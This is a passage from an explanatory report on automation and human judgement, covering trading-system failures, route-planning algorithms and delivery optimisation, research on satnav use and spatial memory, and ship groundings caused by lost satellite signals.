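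The people monitoring orders did no better. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed unexpected figures on a separate risk screen 11 minutes after placing it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates the bank's safety, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but not how an order passed through all of them.

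Neither the Citigroup order nor the Knight update was complex. Once something had gone wrong, both firms depended on people and automation together, and both showed a person a long list of messages that did not make clear what to do. In the Citigroup case, a limit that nobody could override worked better than the warnings. Such limits can also block large intentional trades, which may be why firms set them high.

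### Algorithmic trading on ordinary days

Crashes and software faults are rare, but investors pay the spread on every trade. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld tried to isolate the effect of programs on ordinary trading in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003, the NYSE began to automatically update its published prices, which clerks had previously updated by hand. This gave trading programs faster information. The exchange introduced the system for different shares at different times over several months, so the researchers could compare shares that had it with shares still waiting for it.

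Algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads on large companies' shares, and quoted prices reflected new information sooner. The benefits for small companies were much less clear. Share prices were generally rising during the study period, and the researchers said that their results might not apply in a turbulent or falling market.

Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan addressed part of that gap in 2014, using Nasdaq trades that the exchange had labelled as coming from high-frequency firms. These firms tended to buy before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary pricing errors, including on the most volatile days, which made prices more accurate. They usually had their information only seconds before the rest of the market, so an investor who holds shares for years gains little from it directly.

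In currency markets, Chaboud and colleagues found that algorithmic trading removed mismatches between exchange rates more quickly. The programs tended to trade in the same direction more than people did, but the researchers found no evidence that this made exchange rates more volatile. Similar strategies may still leave a market short of buyers on a very bad day, even if they do little harm on most days.

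Fast traders also profit from slower traders' out-of-date offers, as one of the programs in the Essex experiment did. In Kirilenko and colleagues' data for the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders did about 34% of the buying from sellers' posted offers. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before a price increase and 15% just afterwards. Slower traders may quote wider spreads to cover such losses, which would offset some of the benefit that the other studies measured.

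## Route planning for taxis, delivery vans and commuters

Route planning is easier than automated trading because other people don't react when one driver takes a quicker route. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of variables. Reactions become a problem only when many drivers follow the same advice and slow each other down.

### Finding the quickest route

A route planner treats a map as a set of junctions joined by roads, each with an estimated travel time. It can't try every route. In the Champalimaud Foundation's *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies for expertly navigating their* (2025), researcher Pablo Fernandez Velasco explains that the simplest kind of search would have to evaluate over a billion sequences of streets for a journey of 30 streets, which is about the number produced by choosing between two streets 30 times in a row.

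The standard method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start and keeps only the quickest way found so far to each junction. For example, a driver wants to get from home to the station. The drive from home takes 2 minutes to the church or 4 to the bridge. From the church, it takes 1 minute to the bridge or 8 to the station, and from the bridge it takes 5 minutes to the station. The method first finds that the driver can reach the bridge in 3 minutes through the church, so it drops the 4-minute direct route. It then finds that the quickest way to the station is through the church and the bridge, which takes 8 minutes.

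The planner starts with the nearest place, the church. Its time of 2 minutes is final, because any other way there would go over the bridge, which is further away. Going past the church, it takes 3 minutes to reach the bridge, which replaces the earlier estimate of 4, and 10 minutes to reach the station. The bridge is now the nearest place left. The station is 5 minutes from there, so 8 minutes replaces 10, and the quickest route goes past the church and over the bridge.

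The planner settles each junction only once, so its work grows with the size of the map rather than the number of possible routes. It finds the fastest route according to the travel times on the map, but if one of those times is wrong, it can send the driver on a slower route.

### Ordering a hundred deliveries

A delivery driver also needs to know the order of the stops. A typical Amazon route has 148 stops, and the number of possible orders has 259 digits.

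Dijkstra's shortcut doesn't help much with deliveries. The planner could discard the slower way to the bridge because the rest of the journey was the same either way, but the rest of a delivery route depends on which stops the van has already made. A planner would have to store the best route for every combination of stops made and the van's current position. There are about 10 million such combinations for 20 stops, and the number for 148 stops has 47 digits.

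Most programs therefore start with the stops in any order and look for small changes that shorten the route. For example, a van might have four stops at the corners of a rectangular park, where the sides take 3 and 4 minutes to drive and the diagonal roads take 5. A route that uses both diagonals and the two short sides takes 16 minutes. Replacing the diagonals with the two long sides cuts this to 14. When no small change shortens the route, the program scrambles part of it and tries again, in case a shorter route needs a larger change.

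Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, tested a program of this kind on 1,107 Amazon routes. Given one second per route on a laptop, it found the best possible order for 1,058 of them, and on average its routes were less than half a second longer than the best. They could check this because a slower, exact program had solved all 1,107, in an average of 142 seconds each. An exact method can therefore solve one van's route, but a company with tens of thousands of vans waiting to leave has good reason to accept a near-perfect answer sooner.

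### Finding passengers in Yokohama

Taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, spend more than half their working time looking for passengers, a task that involves many variables and competition from other taxis. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied AI Navi, a program that predicts where people will want a taxi and suggests a route past them. In December 2019, the company that made the program offered drivers a free trial and let them use it as much or as little as they liked. The study covers 62,309 searches by 520 drivers.

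Searches averaged 15.6 minutes with the program on and 11.7 minutes with it off, but drivers tended to switch it on when business was slow, so the difference is a poor measure of its effect. The researchers instead compared each driver's searches with and without the program, adjusting for district, date and hour. They estimated that the program cut search time by 5.1% (margin of error about 1% to 9%), or about 36 seconds from an 11.7-minute search.

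The researchers also ranked the drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in the previous two months. The program cut search time by 7.4% for the least skilled third and 6.1% for the middle third, and made almost no difference to the most skilled. The gap between the top and bottom thirds narrowed by 14%. Skilled drivers followed the advice about as often as the others, so they probably gained less because they already knew most of it.

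Drivers chose when to use the program, so the adjustments could have missed something. The researchers checked this using the previous passenger's drop-off point, which the driver does not choose. Drivers turned the program on sooner in districts they rarely worked in, and accounting for this gave an estimate of 4.7%. The program did not steer drivers towards shorter, cheaper rides.

This is augmentation, because drivers did better with the program than without it. We can't tell from the study how a driver who always obeyed the program would have done. Drivers used it in only 5% of searches, and 319 of the 520 never tried it. It saved less skilled drivers just under a minute per search, which Kanazawa and colleagues suspect was too little to notice. They also warn that if every taxi had the program, drivers might just take passengers from each other.

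*Deskilling tech levels the job market for ride hail drivers* (Acevedo, 2026) summarises a study by Ong and Png, which found that navigation apps allowed people with little geographical knowledge to work as drivers.

### How London taxi drivers plan from memory

London's licensed taxi drivers must memorise the streets within six miles of Charing Cross. In *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2025), 43 of them called out routes street by street. The drivers thought for an average of 13.8 seconds before naming the first street and then took an average of 1.8 seconds between streets. They were quicker to name streets that mark the edge of a district, such as Soho, and slower when the route turned. The number of streets still to come made only a small difference to their speed.

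Researchers conclude that drivers plan in layers, choosing the main boundary streets first and filling in the rest as they speak. *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec, 2025) examines the silent period before drivers name the first street. The drivers seemed to use it to settle the most complicated junctions, even those far from the start.

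*London cabbies' planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (University of York, 2025), a press release about this work, contrasts the drivers with a satnav that "calculates every possible route". Dijkstra's method does not do this, and many modern planners also work out connections between major junctions in advance, much as the drivers seem to. The drivers may be more efficient than current technology, as the release claims, in that they consider few alternatives, but a computer takes a fraction of a second to plan a route that a driver needs about half a minute to plan and recite.

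The experiments tested people alone and measured thinking time, not the quality of the routes. The researchers also told the drivers to ignore congestion, where a driver's experience or a live traffic feed might matter most.

### What UPS saved with ORION

The American parcel company UPS has a program called ORION that puts each driver's 140 to 160 daily stops in order. Before ORION, drivers roughly followed a "base route" that engineers had drawn up for the area, and used their judgement to adapt it to the day's parcels.

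The first version of UPS's route-planning program failed its road tests. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by the UPS staff who built the program, reports that the order of stops changed from day to day regardless of how the van had been loaded, so drivers would have lost time looking for parcels. The program also scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting from them, and the map had some customers in the wrong place.

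For the next version, the team added penalties for moving a stop far from its usual place in the order, for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. For example, if crossing a busy road for the next parcel would save two minutes but adds a three-minute penalty, the program finishes one side of the road first.

UPS's ORION routing program cost $295 million to build and introduce, and had saved $320 million by December 2015. UPS expected it to save between $300 million and $400 million a year once all 55,000 American drivers were using it, partly by cutting 100 million miles of driving, or about 7 miles per driver per working day. A UPS director quoted in Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* says that cutting one mile per driver per day saves $50 million a year. At that rate, 7 miles would be worth about $350 million, so the company's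 figures are at least consistent with each other.

UPS tracked each depot's performance before, during and after introducing ORION. A finance group within UPS, but with no stake in the project, checked the savings. Holland and colleagues mention no control group of depots that changed nothing. The team introducing ORION also corrected maps, updated its measurements of how long tasks take and trained drivers, spending an average of six days on each route. Some of the savings may therefore come from better data and closer attention. The team stayed at each depot until the depot had shown a set improvement for at least two weeks, which could occasionally happen through luck.

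On average, ORION adapted the company's base route better than drivers did by themselves, mainly by reducing repeat visits to the same neighbourhood. Some drivers still beat it, and its builders admit that it misses things a person would easily notice.

### Amazon's drivers as the standard

Amazon and MIT ran a contest in 2021 that treated good drivers' routes as the right answer. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from routes that Amazon's drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Entrants trained programs on 6,112 routes to predict the order of stops on 3,072 others, all of which Amazon rated as high quality. Amazon based the ratings on productivity, customer satisfaction and drivers' experience, but did not publish the exact method.

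A program scored zero if it matched the driver's order, and its score rose the more its order differed, so a program that found a better route than the driver's would have scored worse than one that copied the driver. Cook, Held and Helsgaun, who won the top prize of $100,000, later compared different routes across their 1,107 test cases.

| Route | Average driving time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Not given | 0.915 |
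| Shortest possible | 181 minutes | 0.070 |
| Shortest that finishes each zone before the next | 187 minutes | 0.049 |
| Zone order copied from patterns in earlier routes | Not given | 0.020 |
| The driver's own | 204 minutes | 0 |

The drivers' routes took 23 minutes (12.9%) longer than the shortest possible ones. These times don't include time spent at the stops. If the drivers' order saved nine or ten seconds at each stop, on parking or finding the parcel, it would be just as fast over the day.

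When Cook and colleagues gave their program the order in which the driver had visited the zones, the score dropped to 0.005, so nearly all of the difference between driver and program was in the order of the zones. Amazon had drawn the zones and given the drivers a computed route, which they changed as they went. Cook and colleagues think that the overall shape of the routes probably came from Amazon's software and the small changes from the drivers. If so, the winning program learned a good deal about Amazon's planner and perhaps less about the drivers' knowledge, which the contest was meant to capture.

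### Drivers who leave the planned route

Amazon did not release its computed routes, so outsiders cannot use these data to tell whether drivers gained or lost time by departing from those routes. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021), which uses the contest data, calls the gap between planned and driven routes an open question because real records are so hard to get. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) examines one Amazon route with a driving time of 177 minutes, against 174.5 for a similar computed route. A driver might well accept the extra two and a half minutes for an easier or safer round.

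*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019) compared ordinary car drivers' trip times with the estimates for their recommended routes. Drivers who left the route at least once took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than estimated, and none of them thought their trip had become longer. But there were only 53 cases and they varied widely, so the true average could be anywhere from about zero to 6 minutes. The study also did not compare these drivers with people who followed the route, who would have seemed slow too if the estimates were too optimistic.

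*When to Match* (2026), a study of how to assign orders to delivery drivers, suggests that drivers with few deliveries can finish faster than a planned sequence of stops predicts, because they know the area and take shortcuts. The study used a model trained on actual deliveries to predict how long a driver will take without specifying the order of stops. The differences between ways of assigning orders were larger with this model than with the planned sequences.

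Drivers know things that aren't in the data. Amazon's announcement of the contest, quoted by Cook and colleagues, mentions roads that are hard to navigate, times when traffic is bad, places to park and stops that go well together. UPS drivers knew to avoid a school when pupils were leaving. A driver who knows that three buildings share a courtyard can park once and walk, while a program might plan three separate stops.

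Programs can use this knowledge once somebody records it. UPS, for example, corrected its maps using satellite positioning records of where its vans travelled and parked. Until the knowledge is recorded, the driver's judgement deserves some trust under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because a driver who can't find a parking space learns this at once. Drivers get much worse feedback on whole routes, since they can't see how long another route would have taken. This may be why the car drivers didn't notice their delays.

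To test whether drivers save time by changing the planned route, a company could tell some drivers to follow the plan on randomly chosen days and let them change it on others. It could then compare their total working time, including parking and walking.

### When everybody takes the quickest route

So far, one driver's choice has made no difference to the others. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that when it does, a new road can make every journey longer. *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) illustrates this with six cars travelling from A to B, either through C or through D. The following travel times are the ones usually given for the example, with *N* as the number of cars on a road:

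- A to C, and D to B: 10*N* minutes
- C to B, and A to D: 50 + *N* minutes
- the new road from C to D: 10 + *N* minutes

Without the new road, three cars go through C and three through D, and every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. When the road opens, a driver who normally goes through C can go from A to C to D to B in 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes. This saves the driver 2 minutes, but it puts a fourth car on the road from D to B, which adds 10 minutes to the journey of each of the three drivers who go through D. One of them then switches to the new road too, because it is now a minute quicker.

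| Cars on the new road | Journey through C | Journey through D | Journey by the new road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 minutes | 83 minutes | 81 for the first to try it |
| 1 | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 2 | 92 minutes | 92 minutes | 92 minutes |

Now no driver can save time by changing route, and all six arrive 9 minutes later than before the road opened. Each driver chose the fastest route available at the time. They would all be better off if nobody used the new road, but then any one driver could again save 2 minutes by taking it.

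A navigation app that finds each user the quickest route can leave them all worse off if they all follow it, even though each would benefit from following it alone. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) reviews models in which only some drivers have an app, and which link wide use of the apps to less efficient traffic overall. It also describes a case in which part of the traffic gets stuck at its starting point, forming a queue.

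These results come from models, not from measurements of real cities, and they depend on what drivers would do without an app. Commuters who try out different roads for a few weeks could reach the 92-minute outcome by themselves, in which case the app would change nothing. If they would otherwise have kept to the old roads out of habit, the app would make each trip 9 minutes longer. After an accident, however, an app that sends some drivers round a blocked road helps them and shortens the queue for everyone else, if the other roads have room.

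*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) investigates whether recommendations could steer drivers towards the outcome that is better for all of them. The "price of anarchy" is how much worse the outcome is when everyone chooses selfishly, here 92 minutes against 83, or about 11%. In the example, the app would have to recommend only the two old routes and leave out the new road, even though taking it would save an individual user 2 minutes. Drivers who discovered this might switch to a rival app. A toll on the new road worth slightly more than 2 minutes of a driver's time would remove the incentive to take it without hiding the road.

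## Satellite navigation and people's own sense of direction

A driver who follows an app on every journey gets little practice at finding the way without it. Airline pilots may lose cognitive flying skills in a similar way, so researchers have studied whether satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction. Researchers usually call the devices "GPS", after the American satellites that supply the position, although drivers rely at least as much on the map and spoken directions.

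### Two ways of finding a route

People can find their way by building a mental map or by learning a series of turns. Suppose you walk from a station to your hotel every day. You might remember that the hotel is north of the station, just behind the cathedral, or you might remember to turn left at the bakery and right at the bank. Either will get you there, but if builders close the street by the bakery, only the mental map will help you work out another way.

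Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, explain that navigating by mental map depends on the hippocampus, while navigating by learned turns depends on the caudate nucleus. The hippocampus also supports memories of events, and the caudate nucleus is also involved in habits. Damage to either system impairs the kind of learning that depends on it but spares the other kind. Following a satnav resembles navigating by learned turns, because the driver responds to each instruction without needing to know where the destination is.

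In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 24 people as they navigated or followed instructions. The volunteers, who barely knew Soho in central London beforehand, spent a week learning its 26 streets and took a two-hour tour. The next day, they watched ten films of walks through the area from inside a scanner. They had to choose the best way at each junction in five of the films, and the researchers told them which button to press in the other five.

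When the volunteers were navigating, activity in the rear of the right hippocampus rose as they entered a street with more connections than the last one and fell as they entered one with fewer. Activity did not change in this way when they were following instructions. The volunteers were probably recalling the connections, because people who didn't know Soho could not detect these changes from the films alone.

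Nobody in this experiment used a satnav, and each film lasted only four or five minutes. The hippocampus seems to do less while a person follows instructions, but the experiment did not test whether it works less well afterwards.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for a lasting effect of satnav use. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and used interviews to estimate how many hours each had ever spent using a satnav. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without a navigation aid, so the study compares the unaided navigation of people who had relied on satnavs to different degrees.

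In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as pyramids and a pond in the distance. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. A driver who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" could now choose the wrong path, but one who knew that the object was a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it. In the other maze, the drivers also drew a map and described how they had found the objects.

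People who had used a satnav for more hours did slightly worse just after the regrouping (correlation −0.22), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). They did not learn either maze more slowly. A correlation of −0.22 means that satnav use accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Of the 33 correlations the researchers calculated for the whole group, nine were statistically significant; chance alone would typically produce one or two.

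About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used a satnav most in the meantime had declined more on the second test after the regrouping (−0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). Dahmani and Bohbot think satnav use probably caused the decline, but they caution against strong conclusions.

A sample of 13 people is too small to establish much. The margin of error for the larger correlation runs from −0.91, close to a perfect relationship, to −0.10, hardly any. With so few people, and after the adjustments the researchers made, two unrelated measures would show a correlation stronger than 0.6 about once in 20 tries, and the researchers calculated 22 correlations. They had not planned the follow-up, so the 13 were those they could still reach and who agreed to return. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to use a satnav more or less, so something else could explain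 the link. A driver who had started a tiring new job, for example, might both use a satnav more, because of driving to more unfamiliar places, and do worse on a memory test.

People with a poor sense of direction might simply use satnavs more. To check this, Dahmani and Bohbot asked the drivers to rate their own sense of direction, and found almost no link between the ratings and hours of satnav use (a correlation of 0.07). But the ratings were a poor guide to ability. In one maze they did not predict performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes on one of the tests. Somebody with a poor spatial memory may not realise it, yet still use a satnav more because journeys without one go badly. At the follow-up, the margin of error for this correlation ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which is consistent with almost any relationship.

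### What people learn on a guided route

Experiments can avoid self-selection because the researchers decide who uses the device. In 2008, Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. One group used a satnav, another used a map, and a third walked unaided after an experimenter had guided them along each route once. The walkers then estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route. The satnav group did worse on both tasks than the unaided group, perhaps partly because the unaided group had already walked each route.

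*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a review of 23 studies, reports that the satnav users also walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. The satnav users may have been unfamiliar with the devices, which had small screens at the time. In a later virtual-environment experiment by Münzer and two colleagues, people who followed route directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but learned less about the layout of the place.

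Miola and colleagues pooled the results of 18 of the studies. A negative correlation means that people who used a satnav, or used one more often, did worse.

| Ability | Pooled correlation (margin of error) | Experiments | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the layout of a place | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) | 2 worse with a satnav, 2 better, 2 no different | 5 of 5 negative |
| Finding the way | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) | 6 better with a satnav, 2 worse, 1 no different | 1 positive, 1 negative |
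| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) | None | 9 of 11 negative |

The effects are small. With a correlation of −0.18, about 44% of the heavier users would know a place better than the typical person does, against 56% of the lighter users. The pooled figures also combine observational studies with experiments. The observational studies of people's knowledge of a place all link satnav use to poorer knowledge, but they cannot show whether satnavs weaken people's abilities or people with weaker abilities use satnavs. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations, but their results conflict. Two favoured the satnav, though one of those let people keep using it during the test. Miola and colleagues judged that 16 of the 23 studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

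Most of the experiments also measured what people learned on a single outing, not whether they lost an ability. As an exception, Fajnerová and colleagues (2018) had people use smart glasses with satellite navigation for about three hours a week over three months. Afterwards they found their way about as well as people who had not used the glasses. Miola and colleagues rated this study as having a high risk of bias too.

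Finding the way through a strange town involves many variables and novelty, two of the four kinds of complexity. Most of the wayfinding experiments compared people using a satnav with people using a map, a compass or nothing, so they measured routine performance. Miola and colleagues point to a lack of evidence on failure performance, meaning how well people find their way without the device after relying on it.

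### Larger studies and recorded use

Larger recent studies have mostly found no link between satnav use and performance on navigation tests. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance* (2024), Yavuz, He and colleagues had 817 Americans play a mobile game in which they studied a map and then steered a boat to several points from memory. Scores in this game had previously predicted how well people found their way in London and Paris. Yavuz and colleagues measured reliance on satnavs with Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire, leaving out one question, and found no association with the length of the players' routes. With that many people, they would easily have detected a link as strong as the ones in Montreal.

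The results may differ because people in the Montreal mazes had to learn from what they saw around them, whereas people playing the game had to memorise a map. A habit of following instructions could weaken the first ability without affecting the second.

Both studies relied on people's estimates of their own satnav use. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, also recorded how long 217 adults in Canada and Australia used Google Maps on their phones over two weeks. Neither the recorded time nor people's own estimates were significantly associated with how they rated their sense of direction in a questionnaire. Two weeks may be too short to capture a habit that builds up over years.

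In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) tested 895 drivers aged 65 and over. More frequent satnav users rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. This suggests that some people use satnavs because they lack confidence in their navigation, which could also explain much of the negative link between satnav use and self-rated sense of direction in the review.

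### Designs that help people learn the route

The effect may also depend on how people use the device. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (2024), Miola and colleagues found that people who used satellite navigation to orient themselves did better on a map test but also felt more dependent on the device.

Some designers have tried to involve people more in finding their way. Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory* describes an app that guides people with audio "beacons" instead of turn-by-turn directions. According to *Navig-AI-tion* (2026), Soundscape, a system that uses continuous directional sound, improved people's memory of where places were. The paper also presents a newer guide that plays the sound only when the user is facing the wrong way. Other systems mention landmarks, as in "turn left at the church". *LandmarkLens* (2026), which describes an interface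 of this kind, cites a study in which such instructions helped people learn about their surroundings without trying to.

Giving less guidance does not always protect learning. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment by Gardony and colleagues in which a navigation aid gave only the distance and direction of the target, so people had to choose their own route. The aid still impaired their memory of the place, apparently because it divided their attention.

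Navigation aids that leave more of the work to the user can also make the journey harder. In the virtual-reality tests in *Actionable Guidance Outperforms Map and Compass Cues in Demanding Immersive VR Wayfinding* (2026), people spent the least time looking at an arrow that pointed the way and the most time looking at a compass. The arrow may be safer for a driver in heavy traffic, even if a pedestrian exploring a city would learn more from the compass.

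### Following the device into danger

Automation bias can lead even drivers with an excellent sense of direction to follow a satnav into a river, without any loss of skill. In 1998, for example, a car near Potsdam in Germany ended up in the Havel because its navigation system had not made clear that the route crossed the river by ferry.

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, collected news reports of 158 serious incidents involving navigation devices, in which 52 people died. Of these incidents, 90 were crashes, 31 left a vehicle stuck or stranded, often on a dirt road in bad weather, and 25 were long detours. One group of skiers heading for the Alpine resort of La Plagne ended up in Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

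The researchers could identify a technical cause in 120 cases. In 64 of these, the device had missing or wrong details about a road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge over it. Three of the 64 involved a ferry line that the device treated as a road. Only five of the 120 involved roads or other features that were missing from the map or drawn wrongly. A lorry driver who hits a low bridge may therefore have had no reason to doubt the route until it was too late.

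In the reports that made clear whether drivers were in their home area, 78% were not. One who drove into a swamp explained, "This was the road it told me to take". People use satnavs more in places they don't know, so the figure does not measure how much riskier unfamiliar roads are. But it makes sense that these drivers had trouble spotting a bad route, since even someone good at building mental maps does not yet have one of a new place.

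Other incidents happened because drivers were looking at the device, not because they followed its directions. Distraction was more common in the deadlier incidents, and one driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

News reports probably include too many deaths and too few minor incidents, and nearly all the reports in the study came from English-speaking countries. Lin and colleagues had no count of safe journeys, or of people whom a satnav had kept out of trouble. The study can therefore show what goes wrong, but not how often, or whether satnavs make driving more dangerous overall. Lin and colleagues recommend better road data, and routes that take account of the weather and the type of vehicle, which would help drivers whatever their sense of direction.

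### When the loss matters

A weaker sense of direction makes little practical difference to most people while their satellite navigation works. They usually reach their destination at least as easily as they would with a map, and a commuter whose phone dies can follow road signs or ask somebody. Dahmani and Bohbot worry that heavy use could also harm the hippocampus, but they did not scan participants' brains.

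For some older people, the benefits of a satnav may outweigh the loss of practice in finding their own way. In Morrissey and colleagues' study, satnav users drove about 6,900 miles a year and non-users about 5,500. Among people with poor scores on an orientation test, satnav users also drove more than non-users. People who drive a lot may be more likely to buy a satnav, but older people with a poor sense of direction tend to cut back on driving, so satnavs could help some of them stay independent for longer.

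Losing a sense of direction matters more where mistakes are dangerous and help is far away. Inuit hunters in northern Canada traditionally find their way by the wind, the patterns of snowdrifts and the stars. Dahmani and Bohbot cite research by the anthropologists Aporta and Higgs, who warned that the direct route on a satellite receiver may not be safe there, and that relying on the device can be fatal if it breaks down. Ships' crews can face a similar danger, because there are no road signs at sea.

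## The grounding of the Royal Majesty and the loss of satellite signals

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, off Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought they were 17 nautical miles further east, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The ship had been drifting off course for more than a day, and other instruments on the bridge could have revealed the error.

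### How a loose cable moved the ship 17 miles

According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, when the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. It chirped for one second and then showed the small codes "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm.

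The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read this mark, because they expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank data. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimate as if it were a satellite position.

Dead reckoning of this kind does not account for wind or current pushing a ship sideways. The NTSB estimated that the wind that day could have created a current of 0.32 knots, enough to move the ship about 11 miles in the 33.5 hours before the grounding. The wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides. A 17-mile error over that time requires an average drift of only about half a knot, which would put a ship travelling at 16 knots less than two degrees off course.

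The ship drifted almost exactly at right angles to its course, so it did not seem early or late. At about 6:45 pm, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. By then the ship was about 15 miles off course, and another buoy happened to lie 15 miles from the first, in almost the same direction as the drift. Sun glare kept him from identifying the buoy by eye, but he told the captain that they had passed the entrance.

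The second officer took over at 8 pm and missed several more warnings.

| Time | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:30 pm | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on Nantucket | The second officer takes no action |
| 8:42 pm | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship at a position far outside the lanes | The ship does not respond |
| By 9:45 pm | The next buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the captain he has seen it |
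| Shortly after 10:10 pm | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer takes no action |
| 10:20 pm | The ship swerves | The second officer starts steering by hand, five minutes before the grounding |

### Checking the system against itself

The officers checked their position every hour by plotting the coordinates from the GPS receiver on a paper chart. The plotted positions agreed with the electronic map because both used the same receiver.

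The autopilot's alarm had a similar weakness. It sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they contained the same error. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier GPS problems, and the officers had come to rely on it.

The bridge also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio transmitters on land. The officers expected GPS and Loran-C to agree to within about a mile near Bermuda, and at a drift of half a knot the difference would have exceeded that after about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 pm and 6 pm and found a difference of about a mile. By then the ship was roughly 14 miles off course, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

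An independent check is valuable because two unrelated faults seldom occur together. In an invented example, GPS is wrong on 1 voyage in 1,000 and Loran on 1 in 100. If their faults are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1 voyage in 100,000. Copying the GPS position onto paper leaves the risk of an unnoticed error at 1 in 1,000.

The grounding was mainly a failure of oversight, because the officers knew other ways to fix their position. When the captain reached the bridge, he switched on the second radar, set it to a range of 12 miles and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. The radar already in use was set to 6 miles. The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

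The GPS receiver had worked well for more than three years, and such reliability encourages automation complacency, the failure to check a machine that has nearly always worked. The second officer's false report about the buoy is an example of automation bias. He testified that he made the report because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

The NTSB also blamed the company's training. Officers had learned to use the system on the job, mostly while it was working normally, so they had little practice at recognising its faults. They lacked knowledge of the automation more than navigational skill. Of the four kinds of complexity, only novelty was present, since the officers had plenty of time and few variables to consider. The case shows how people and automation performed together after a failure, but includes no comparison with a crew navigating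 by hand.

### Groundings on electronic charts

A louder alarm might not have prevented the Royal Majesty's grounding. On 22 October 2023, the ferry Marco Polo was sailing along the Swedish coast when a fault in the old software of one of its two GPS receivers set the receiver's date back to 2004. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the electronic chart rejected the receiver's data and switched to dead reckoning, and alarms sounded repeatedly over ten minutes.

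The officers were changing watch at the time. The officer going off duty knew that the receiver had lost its position and assumed that his replacement knew too. After the crew acknowledged the alarms, only small markings remained on the chart display. The display showed the ship drifting two degrees to the right, but it was actually drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four or five degrees puts a ship 2.4 to 3 miles off course in two hours. In fog, the ship passed west of the island of Hanö instead of 0.8 miles east of it, and hit a shoal.

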